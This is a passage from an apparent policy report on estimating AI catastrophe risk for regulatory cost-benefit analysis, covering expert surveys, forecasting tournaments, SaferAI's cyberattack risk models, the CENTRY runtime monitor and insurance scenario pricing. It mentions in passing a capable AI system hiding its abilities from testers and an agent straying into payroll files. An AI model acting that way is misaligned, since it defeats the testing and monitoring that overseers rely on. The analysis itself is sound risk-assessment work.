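The projections of AI's economic value may also be too high because they leave out accidents. Jackson (2026), in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that damaging AI incidents could become a normal part of economic life. The argument draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who thought that accidents were inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Companies are now adding AI agents, which act on their own, to systems of that kind. Jackson describes four possible futures, all with large gross benefits from AI:

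| Scenario | Accidents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly small and local | Large net benefit |
| 2 | More frequent or larger, with some cascading failures | Small net benefit |
| 3 | Frequent major disruption that spreads across industries or countries | Small net cost |
| 4 | Near-catastrophic damage, repeated worldwide | Large net cost |

In Jackson's scenarios, many moderate accidents could offset most of what AI adds to the economy, even if none of them is a catastrophe. Jackson gives no probabilities or dollar values for these scenarios.

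In the two middle scenarios, small differences in safety have large effects. Jackson compares the first country to obtain advanced AI with a later one whose accident costs are 5 percent lower. If AI brings each country $100 billion a year in gross benefits and accidents cost the leader $95 billion a year, the leader's net gain is $5 billion a year and the follower's is $9.75 billion. A follower that starts five years late therefore catches up in total net benefit about ten years after the leader began.

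The same arithmetic applies to a rule's forgone benefits. If accidents cost 80 percent of what AI produces, a month's delay forgoes only a fifth of that month's gross benefit. A rule that cut those accident costs by 5 percent would raise AI's net benefit by 20 percent.

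## Probabilities from surveys and forecasters

The testing rule example assumes that, without the rule, a $200 billion disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. For an event with no precedent, such a number usually comes from people's judgment. Since 2022, researchers have asked thousands of AI scientists and hundreds of forecasters how likely an AI catastrophe is. The answers differ enormously, and most cover a different outcome or period from the one an impact assessment needs.

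### The 2023 survey and the 2022 tournament

For the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, wrote in October 2023 to people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They offered $50 for a reply and got 2,778, a response rate of 15 percent. Those who received a question about extinction saw one of three versions, chosen at random:

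| Respondents estimated the probability of | Number | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same outcome as in the first version, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second version describes only one way AI could cause extinction, so its probability can't be higher than the first version's, yet its median answer was twice as high. Adding a deadline of 100 years should have lowered the answers, but the median stayed at 5 percent. The answers look more like rough impressions of a serious risk than calculated probabilities.

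The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more careful answers in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters (generalists with strong records in earlier forecasting contests), and most of the rest were specialists in particular risks. Participants explained their forecasts in writing, argued in teams and revised their numbers. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize, so on the long-range questions the organizers rewarded participants for predicting what others would forecast.

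*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.38 percent. People who quote the tournament often give only one of these figures. For example, IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* puts the result "near 3 per cent".

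### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The institute now surveys a standing panel every month, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced. The panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In May and June 2026, it answered questions about catastrophe, with results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. A catastrophe meant that AI directly caused the deaths of more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves:

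| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

To use these figures, an agency would also need the probability of each scenario. If rapid progress had a 25 percent chance and slow progress the other 75 percent, the risk by 2100 would be about 4 percent.

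Individual researchers have given much higher numbers. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026). He gave the estimate after a colleague resigned over similar concerns, CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

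*Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considers current risks low, and it describes Hubinger's 10 percent estimate as the chance without proper safeguards. An agency would need to know whether Hubinger meant it that way, because a regulatory baseline includes the safeguards developers will adopt anyway. Hubinger presumably knows more about unreleased models than most survey respondents do, but the estimate is still one person's judgment.

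### Converting to a yearly probability

The cost-benefit formula needs a probability for each year. If the yearly probability p is constant, the chance of getting through n years without the event is (1 − p)^n. This must equal 1 − P, where P is the probability over the whole period, so:

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

Over 75 years, a 5 percent probability is about 0.07 percent a year, and 0.38 percent is about 0.005 percent a year. Hubinger's estimate, more than 10 percent within ten years, is more than 1 percent a year. Dividing the probability P by the number of years n gives almost the same answers here, but it understates the annual probability when P is large. For a 62 percent chance over 25 years, division gives 2.5 percent a year, while the formula 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n) gives 3.8 percent.

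| Estimate | Outcome | Period | Probability | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | 0.38% | 0.005% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | More than 10% of people die | To 2100 | 2% | 0.03% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | 3% | 0.04% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment | 100 years | 5% | 0.05% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | More than 10% of people die | To 2100 | 10% | 0.14% |
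| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | 10 years | Over 10% | Over 1% |

The survey question without a deadline can't go in this table, because there is no n.

The constant rate is an assumption, and the panel's answers don't fit it well. Under rapid progress, those answers imply a risk of about 0.2 percent a year until 2050 and about 0.1 percent a year after that. An agency assessing a rule over the next ten years should therefore use about 0.2 percent a year, not the 0.14 percent derived from the figure for 2100.

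An agency also has to choose between the median and the mean. In the survey version with a 100-year deadline, the mean was 14.4 percent, or about 0.16 percent a year, three times the rate from the median. The mean is the right choice for calculating an expected loss if each respondent is equally likely to be correct, but the few people who answer 80 or 90 percent strongly influence it.

### What the spread does to the result

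The table assumes that the testing rule removes 8 percent of the extinction risk, based on the earlier figures of 80 percent coverage and 10 percent effectiveness. It values the deaths of all Americans at $4,290 trillion, as before. The last column assumes instead that the rule removes only a thousandth of the risk.

| Yearly probability of extinction | Yearly benefit if the rule removes 8% of the risk | Yearly benefit if it removes 0.1% |
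|---|---|---|
| 0.005% (superforecasters) | $17 billion | $0.2 billion |
| 0.07% (5% over 75 years) | $235 billion | $2.9 billion |
| 1.05% (10% over ten years) | $3.6 trillion | $45 billion |

The highest benefit in each column is about 200 times the lowest. If the rule removes 8 percent of the risk, this spread does not affect the decision, because even the superforecasters' figure gives a benefit far above the rule's $500 million cost. If the rule removes 0.1 percent, it produces a net loss on the superforecasters' figure and a net benefit on the other two. A program that cost 1 percent of GDP, or $310 billion a year, and removed 8 percent of the risk would be worthwhile only on the highest estimate.

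The spread therefore matters most for expensive programs and for rules with a small effect. For a cheap rule, the decision depends more on how much of the extinction risk it removes, and none of these groups estimated that share for a testing rule. The 8 percent was an assumption about a $200 billion event, and tests that catch a model helping with a cyberattack might do little about a more capable system that hides its abilities from testers.

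An agency also cannot use the probability of extinction as the probability of the $200 billion event, since smaller disasters are presumably more likely. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the 2026 panel a closer question, about the probability that AI would drive an event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median answer was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among the public. The experts' figure is equivalent to about 3.8 percent a year.

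That is nearly four times the 1 percent in the testing rule example, but the harm could be far smaller. If every event killed 50 people, a loss of $710 million at the current VSL, the expected harm would be $27 million a year. If every event did $100 billion of damage, the expected harm would be $3.8 billion a year. Removing 8 percent of the risk would be worth about $2 million a year in the first case and $300 million in the second, and the testing rule costs more than either amount.

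Events far above the threshold could reverse that result, but the question doesn't show how common they would be. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Tests for dangerous capabilities might not detect such errors.

### Who answers

Some of the variation comes from who chooses to answer. Organizers of a public event at Harvard asked the audience a question adapted from the survey of AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before the event, the mean answer was 50.5 percent and the median was between 40 and 60 percent, about ten times the researchers' median. People who choose to attend an event about extinction are probably more worried than most. The paper also points to differences in wording and to more than two years of AI progress between the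 surveys.

The same problem may affect the expert groups, though less severely. Grace and colleagues kept their survey invitations vague to avoid attracting people with strong views, and found no sign of a large bias in who replied. But respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9 percent, compared with 5 percent for those who had thought about it little. Grace and colleagues note that thinking about a subject may improve a forecast, or that worried people may think about it more.

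It is hard to decide whose expertise counts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 percent, with his fellow computer scientist Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Its survey found that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. An agency that consulted only safety specialists would get better-informed answers, but from people who had mostly chosen the field because they were concerned about AI risk.

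### Wording and undefined outcomes

Small changes in a question's wording can alter the answers more than any real disagreement does. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. When they asked the same about every occupation, the date was 2116. Respondents who were given a probability and asked for a year also expected machines to master every task in half the time expected by those who were given a year and asked for a probability.

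The institute's survey of the public alongside the 2022 tournament produced the most extreme case. The median estimate of extinction risk from AI was 5 percent in one format and 1 in 15 million when the researchers asked for odds and gave examples of other unlikely events. An agency could justify or reject almost any rule by choosing between those formats. Specialists may be less suggestible, but some tournament participants may have stayed close to the seven earlier estimates listed in their briefing on AI risk, four of which were 5 percent.

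The outcome often has no clear meaning. "Severe disempowerment" could describe a world in which humans have lost control of their future but are alive and rich. An analyst can't value that outcome at $13 million per person, so treating the researchers' 5 percent as a probability of death overstates expected deaths.

The Delphi study of 272 experts has this problem too, because its definition of a catastrophe includes intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the experts saw a 20 percent chance that, within five years, AI would either acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do enough harm to kill millions of people. An expert who gave 20 percent might have expected a $100 billion loss in which nobody died, though a reader could easily take the figure as a forecast of deaths.

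According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the experts gave 18 of the study's 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85 percent. The risks overlap, so the true figure would be lower, and an assessment that added them together would count the same events several times.

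The 2026 panel's questions are much better suited to an assessment because they specify a number of deaths and a date. The panel's forecasts can also inform the baseline. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

### Debate and past accuracy

Participants in the 2022 tournament had four months and a financial incentive to share their best arguments, but Karger and colleagues found that neither side materially changed the other's views. The researchers suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because no outcome would prove them wrong for decades. Consistent with this, those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how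 worried others were.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports forecasts from 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, half of them concerned and half skeptical. Participants estimated the probability that more than 60 percent of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 32 percent among the concerned participants and 1 percent among the skeptics. An assessment should show the two results separately, because an average of about 16 percent would represent almost nobody's view.

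Past accuracy would be a fair way to choose between the experts and the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* compares forecasts on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions with what happened. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which experts had assigned a probability of 8.6 percent and superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, experts had assigned an average probability of 24.6 percent to the actual outcomes, and superforecasters 9.7 percent.

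This is some reason to doubt the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk. They raised it more than fourfold when the organizers told them to assume that human-level or transformative AI would arrive by 2070, so the low estimate depended partly on their expecting slow AI progress. But the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the short-range questions. Both were too optimistic about green technology, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change.

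The check provides better support for combining forecasts, since the participants' median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. It does not help in choosing between 0.38 percent and 3 percent, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks.

There are no past AI catastrophes against which to check forecasters' probabilities. If a forecaster's 3 percent estimates are accurate, about 3 in 100 of those events should happen. If none happened, it would take about 100 independent cases to conclude with 95 percent confidence that 3 percent was too high. Nobody can observe 100 independent outcomes of AI development. Forecasters who predict AI benchmark results well may not be as good at estimating the risk of extinction.

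Forecasts of ordinary losses are easier to test. The 2026 panel's median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the forecasts were $46 billion and $70 billion. The FBI's next annual report will provide the first check. An agency could use the range for a rule on fraud, but the $24 billion gap in 2031 reflects only the effect of faster AI progress, not all the losses AI causes.

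### Expert judgment in other regulation

Agencies have long used structured expert judgment when they lack measurements. In 2006 the EPA had interviewers ask twelve experts how much cutting fine particles in the air would lower death rates. It used their separate answers in its impact assessment of a stricter air quality standard. The 2003 Circular A-4 also suggests using expert judgment in a formal probability analysis and gives the Delphi method as an example. An assessment of an AI rule that used an expert panel would therefore follow accepted practice.

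Expert judgment is acceptable for rare events as well. In the 1990s, the Department of Energy asked ten earth scientists for the yearly probability that a volcano would disrupt the planned nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Their combined estimate was roughly 1 in 70 million. No volcano had ever disrupted a waste site, but the scientists could map and date past eruptions nearby. The EPA's experts also had many studies of air pollution and deaths. Experts on AI catastrophe have much less such evidence, so these precedents support the use of expert judgment more strongly than they support any particular estimate of AI risk.

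In some versions of the procedure, analysts first ask experts questions with known answers and then give more weight to those who do well. Analysts could use the tournament's resolved questions this way for forecasts of AI progress. For extinction forecasts, weighting people by their accuracy would be hard to justify because of the lack of correlation.

An agency could reasonably use the 2026 panel's figures as a range for catastrophic risk, with slow and rapid progress shown separately. For its main estimate, it would do better to commission its own panel. The experts would estimate deaths and dollar losses inside the country over the ten years of the assessment, first without the proposed rule and then with it. Their estimates would still be guesses, but they would provide the risk reduction that the formula requires, and the agency could compare the experts' reasons with the steps in a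 risk model.

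## Probabilities from risk models and insurers' scenario pricing

If one expert puts the chance of an AI disaster at 3 percent and another at 0.4 percent, a reader can't tell where their reasoning differs. A risk model splits the estimate into parts, such as how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed, and analysts can check some of those parts against records. Engineers have long assessed nuclear power plants this way. Researchers have built similar models for AI-assisted cyberattacks, and others have proposed asking insurers to price AI disasters that have never happened.

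### From attackers to yearly losses

A causal-chain model follows a harm from its source to its cost. For a cyberattack, the calculation is:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 gangs each make 50 attempts a year, 10 percent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected loss is $100 million a year. The table shows the effect if AI increases every factor somewhat.

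| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Change | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 130 | × 1.3 | 24% |
| Attempts per attacker | 50 | 60 | × 1.2 | 17% |
| Probability of success | 10% | 15% | × 1.5 | 38% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 | × 1.25 | 21% |
| Expected yearly loss | $100 million | $293 million | × 2.9 | 100% |

No factor rises by more than half, but the loss almost triples because the factors multiply. The last column therefore compares their logarithms. AI causes $193 million of the $293 million loss, so the attributable fraction is 66 percent.

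An agency could use the same model to estimate what a rule would prevent. Suppose the testing rule leads developers to add safeguards that keep 40 percent of attackers from getting any help from AI. The rule would then prevent roughly 40 percent of the $193 million, or $77 million a year. If those attackers could get the same help from an open-weight model, the rule would prevent almost nothing.

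### SaferAI's ransomware model

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has published nine models with these four factors. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, cover attacks ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In one model, a moderately skilled gang breaks into a small business through a flaw in software that faces the internet. The gang copies the company's data, locks its computers and demands a ransom. Murray and colleagues built the model in six steps:

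1. They chose the scenario from many combinations of attacker, target and method, favoring attacks that were already common and that AI seemed likely to help.
2. They divided the attack into stages using ATT&CK, a public catalog of hackers' methods from the US nonprofit MITRE. Its 14 categories include getting into a network, moving through it and extracting data. In the model, the attack fails if any stage fails.
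3. They estimated each factor without AI from incident data, police and company reports, and an expert's review.
4. They chose two benchmarks to represent an AI system's hacking ability.
5. They asked experts how each factor would change as that ability improved.
6. They combined the answers in a simulation.

Murray and colleagues use "baseline" to mean the case without AI. An impact assessment's baseline includes criminals' existing use of AI, so an agency that confused the two would credit its rule with removing all the help AI gives attackers.

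The fourth step uses benchmark results. Cybench contains 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws from programs that pay people to find them. Murray and colleagues ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and picked five from each. For each selected task, the experts assumed that criminals had unrestricted access to an AI system that could do that task and all the easier ones. An analyst testing a new AI model can therefore find the hardest of these tasks it solves and look up the experts' values for that level, without a new survey.

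Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert estimated the model's ten factors at five levels of AI ability, for a total of 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts also gave reasons, discussed them in an online workshop and then revised their numbers. Each run of the simulation selected one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values.

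The experts' estimates of total risk rose with each step up in AI ability. The experts agreed fairly well on probabilities of success but much less on quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, and they disagreed more about quantities as the tasks got harder. The average increase in risk was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated results, so a minority of very high results accounted for much of it.

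Some answers also looked like mistakes. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its baseline value without AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for all five tasks. In a group of nine, one such expert supplies a ninth of the simulated results.

### Experts simulated by AI

Surveying human experts this way takes weeks or months, so Murray and colleagues did it for only one risk model. For the other eight, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, role-play five cybersecurity experts.

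They also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware model to compare them with the humans. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. Such gaps multiply, so if the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage are each half as large, the expected loss is one-eighth as large. In some cases, the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were more than ten times those of the simulated experts.

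Expected losses were higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine models, and amateur phishing had the largest increase. Losses were higher still if AI could solve every benchmark task. No single factor caused most of the increase across all the models, so a rule aimed at only one, such as the number of attackers, would work better against some attacks than others.

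In the other two models, which covered espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, AI lowered the expected loss. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But part of the fall occurred because they tended to give narrow, symmetrical ranges even where the original range was wide and lopsided.

Murray and colleagues calculate the average for a quantity as (low + 4 × best guess + high) ÷ 6. Suppose that without AI the damage is most likely $1 million but could be anything from $0.5 million to $10 million, for an average of $2.4 million. A simulated expert who thinks AI makes attacks worse might give a best guess of $1.5 million and a range of $1 million to $2 million, for an average of $1.5 million. The average falls by 38 percent even though the best guess rises by half.

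SaferAI's companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes four checks on the simulated experts. For example, researchers tested whether the estimates rose with task difficulty and compared them with human estimates. None of the checks compared the estimates with losses from real attacks.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes some recent work as promising. In that work, simulated and human estimates were highly correlated, but a high correlation isn't enough for a cost-benefit analysis. If the simulated estimates were always exactly a tenth of the human ones, the correlation would be perfect and the rule's estimated benefit would be ten times too small.

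Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, though they think the models can help people compare risks and set priorities. That seems right, and the models may be most useful for finding where analysts disagree. For example, two analysts who disagree only about the number of new attackers would know to investigate that number.

Models like these could also help regulators compare companies' safety thresholds. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), the AI company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of an attack, while xAI defined catastrophic misuse by more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A risk model could convert Magic's threshold into an expected loss if analysts knew how many more attacks the lower cost would produce.

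The method has not worked as well for catastrophic harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies it to cyberattacks and biological weapons. Public incident data and tests on simulated networks help set the values for cyberattacks, but the paper finds the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a quantitative minimum for the threshold.

### Steps that depend on one another

Multiplying the average success rates of an attack's stages can badly understate the probability that the whole attack succeeds. Suppose an attack has three stages, and half of all gangs are skilled. Skilled gangs succeed at each stage 90 percent of the time and unskilled gangs 10 percent of the time, so the average at every stage is 50 percent. Multiplying the three averages gives an estimate of 12.5 percent. But skilled gangs complete 73 percent of their attacks and unskilled gangs 0.1 percent, so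 36.5 percent of all attacks succeed, almost three times the estimate.

Murray and colleagues deal with this by asking how likely each stage is to succeed if the previous one did. In the example, the correct probabilities are 50, 82 and 89 percent, which multiply to 36.5 percent. The method works if experts take into account that most gangs that reach the third stage are skilled, which is difficult to do fifty times in a row.

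The four main factors depend on one another too. If more attacks succeed, more criminals may take up ransomware. Companies may also respond with better defenses, which Murray and colleagues leave out because they expect attackers to adopt AI sooner than defenders. That may be reasonable over one year, but an impact assessment often covers ten, and leaving out defenses for that long would probably overstate the harm.

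An agency can't get the total cyber risk by adding up the nine models' estimates. Each model covers a narrow type of attack, so the sum would leave out many others. It could also count some losses twice, because the model of criminals who sell stolen passwords includes the cost of ransomware attacks that use those passwords.

### Guessed inputs that look measured

A risk model can make a guess look like a measurement, because some of its inputs really are measured. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives an example that it clearly labels as illustrative. It estimates a company's yearly legal liability for its AI system's failures:

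10^6.5 × 10^−2 × 10^−2 × 10^−3 × 10^4.5 = 10^4, or $10,000

The first number is about 3 million queries a year, and the last is damages of about $32,000 per case. The three fractions in between are the share of queries that are risky, the share of those on which the system fails, and the share of failures that lead to legal action. Researchers can measure the failure rate with a benchmark, although users' queries may differ from the test questions. The other inputs are round powers of ten.

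If each of the five inputs could be three times too high or too low, the liability could be from $41 to $2.4 million. If the errors are independent, and each input has a 90 percent chance of being within its threefold range, 90 percent of results fall between about $900 and $120,000. A more precise benchmark would hardly narrow that range, because the other four inputs would be just as uncertain.

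An assessment that uses such a model should therefore mark each input as measured, extrapolated or guessed, and show how much the result changes when each guess changes. In SaferAI's ransomware model, the benchmark scores are measured and much of the case without AI comes from records. The estimate of how much an AI with a given score helps a real criminal comes entirely from judgment, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data on this exist. Experiments comparing attackers with and without AI could provide some, but only for the AI systems available at the time and not for attacks by a state's best hackers.

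### Estimating risk while a system runs

Once companies are using an AI system, its behavior provides new evidence. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose software that would monitor a deployed system and keep revising an estimate of its risk. They define risk as expected harm and divide it approximately into three parts:

risk ≈ risk from data + risk from hardware + risk from the model

CENTRY repeatedly predicts how the AI system will interact with its surroundings, measures how far the actual behavior differs, infers which of the three parts could explain the difference, and updates its estimates. For example, if a company's customer service agent started opening payroll files, its behavior would differ greatly from the prediction. If the change began just after the company installed a new version of the model, CENTRY might raise its estimate of the risk from the model and limit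 the agent's use of the model.

An agency couldn't take a probability of disaster from CENTRY. Banerjee and Raju state that the software infers risk ratings from behavior and doesn't directly observe harm, its size or its probability. They prove that under certain assumptions the system keeps risk within a set budget. This protects the public only if the ratings rise and fall with real harm, which nobody can check for a disaster that has never happened. The division into three parts is also a bookkeeping device, since a single fault may come from both the data and the model.

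CENTRY would be more useful after a rule takes effect than before. An agency could require this kind of monitoring and use the records to see whether risky behavior became less common, which would give it better evidence for its next assessment.

### Dark speculation

Causal-chain models work best for attacks that already happen. For disasters without a precedent, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different procedure. An agency (a government body, nonprofit or insurer) writes a detailed scenario of one disaster. A separate group of underwriters, who assess and price risks for insurers, estimates the disaster's yearly probability and cost. The agency adds the result to a running total, publishes it and writes the next scenario.

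The model behind the procedure comes from insurance. The total loss X over a period t is a random number of disasters, each with a random size:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of disasters, and each Z is the loss from one of them. In the simplest version, disasters arrive at a constant average rate, and one disaster doesn't make another more or less likely. The expected yearly loss is then the yearly rate times the average loss, and an analyst can add up the results for different kinds of disaster.

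Suppose underwriters price three AI scenarios:

| Scenario | Yearly rate | Loss | Expected yearly loss | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A week-long failure of a payment network | 1% | $10 billion | $0.1 billion | 3% |
| An attack on power grids in several states | 0.2% | $200 billion | $0.4 billion | 13% |
| An engineered pandemic | 0.05% | $5 trillion | $2.5 billion | 83% |
| Total | 1.25% | | $3 billion | 100% |

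The expected loss is $3 billion a year, although about 99 years in 100 would pass with no loss. The rarest scenario accounts for 83 percent of the total, and its rate is the hardest to estimate because the event is expected only once in 2,000 years. If that rate is wrong by a factor of five, the total could be as low as $1 billion or as high as $13 billion. The same error in the rate for the payment network scenario would move the total only between about $2.9 billion and $3.4 billion.

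These errors could change a decision. If the testing rule removed 8 percent of the risk from all three scenarios, its benefit would be $240 million a year, about half its cost. At the higher pandemic rate, the benefit would be just over $1 billion, twice the cost.

The loss in each scenario is also uncertain. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), a paper on companies' ordinary cyber risk, draws losses from a log-normal distribution, in which most losses are moderate and a few are very large, but notes that this understates the extreme tail. A company worried about routine break-ins might accept that, but in an assessment of catastrophic harm, the tail accounts for most of the expected loss.

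Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the scenario writers and the underwriters independent. A writer's job is to make a disaster plausible, and underwriters who didn't help write the story can more easily judge it to be very unlikely. In the model, their review improves the estimate if they lower the rate enough as the imagined disaster becomes more extreme. Carpenter and colleagues assume that the two groups are independent and haven't tested whether real underwriters behave this way. An agency could test this by having some underwriters help write the scenarios and comparing their estimates with those of underwriters who saw only the finished text.

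They also use the model to compare this procedure with relying on past events. An analyst who doesn't speculate notices only a fraction π of the imagined risk. If π is 25 percent and the true expected loss is $3 billion a year, the analyst's estimate is $2.25 billion too low.

That result depends on the assumption that underwriters' errors in estimating losses average out to zero. If the underwriters instead estimated three times the true expected loss, their figure would be $9 billion, which is further from the truth than zero. Carpenter and colleagues do consider overanxious underwriters, and find that false alarms are more likely in the early rounds, when one frightening scenario has a large effect on the average.

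### The terrorism-insurance data call

The US government already does something similar for terrorism. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, certain insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover, and the federal government pays most of the losses above a threshold. Each year, the Treasury Department describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. It began these "data calls" in 2016 and made them compulsory for all but the smallest insurers in 2017.

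The scenarios are very specific. In one, a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive cesium-137 explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and the wind carries the cesium about 10 kilometers northeast. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centers in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malware.

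*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, August 2026) proposes that the government set up a similar exercise for catastrophic AI risk. It reports that at least 90 percent of the relevant insurers respond, and that the terrorism program costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year. It also notes that people considered terrorism almost uninsurable in late 2001, and that there is now a large market for terrorism insurance.

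Their most convincing argument is that many loss estimates would apply regardless of the cause. A week without cloud computing costs a hospital much the same whether terrorists, an AI system or a faulty update caused it. An AI data call could therefore improve the estimate of harm in a cost-benefit analysis (H in the formula for net benefit).

A similar data call for AI would help less with estimating probability. In the terrorism data call, as Carpenter and colleagues describe it, insurers report how much an attack would cost but not how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriting to restrain exaggerated fears of AI by giving less weight to implausible disasters, but that requires estimates of likelihood, as in the 2025 proposal. The Treasury would have to add that question, and underwriters have no more records of AI catastrophes than the forecasters in expert surveys do.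 An insurer also loses nothing by reporting too low a probability to the Treasury, whereas it loses money if it sells cover too cheaply and disaster strikes.

The losses would need adjusting as well, because insurers report what their policies would pay. In the Atlanta scenario, they estimate property damage, business interruption and the medical expenses covered by workers' compensation. If an AI disaster killed 10,000 people, an impact assessment would count $142 billion for the deaths at the current VSL. Insurance claims would leave out most of that amount, as well as uninsured losses.

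The procedure would be much more useful to a regulator if each scenario included a point at which someone could have prevented the disaster, a change Carpenter and colleagues suggested in 2025. In their example, a terrorist asks an AI system for toxic chemicals that are cheap to make, then spreads one on the New York subway. A company that monitored such requests could alert the authorities in time.

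Underwriters, like an expert panel, could price each scenario twice, with and without the proposed rule. If they estimated the yearly rate of the $200 billion attack at 0.2 percent without the testing rule and 0.15 percent with it, the benefit would be $100 million a year.

### Scenarios that nobody lists

Every method that adds up scenarios leaves out the ones nobody has thought of. In the example above, one missing scenario with a yearly rate of 0.02 percent and a loss of $10 trillion would add $2 billion a year to the expected loss, raising it by two-thirds. Murray and colleagues say that entirely new kinds of AI-enabled attack would need a different approach from theirs. Carpenter and colleagues divide disasters into those that have happened, those people have imagined and those known to God alone. Further speculation moves some disasters from the third group to the second, but their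 estimate never includes those still in the third.

An agency could roughly estimate how many scenarios are missing by having two teams write lists separately. Suppose each team lists 20 scenarios, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's scenarios, so it may have found half of all scenarios, which suggests a total of about 40. The two lists together contain 30, so about 10 are missing. The true number is probably higher, because people with similar training tend to think of the same disasters and overlook the same ones. The method also gives no probability or cost for the missing scenarios.

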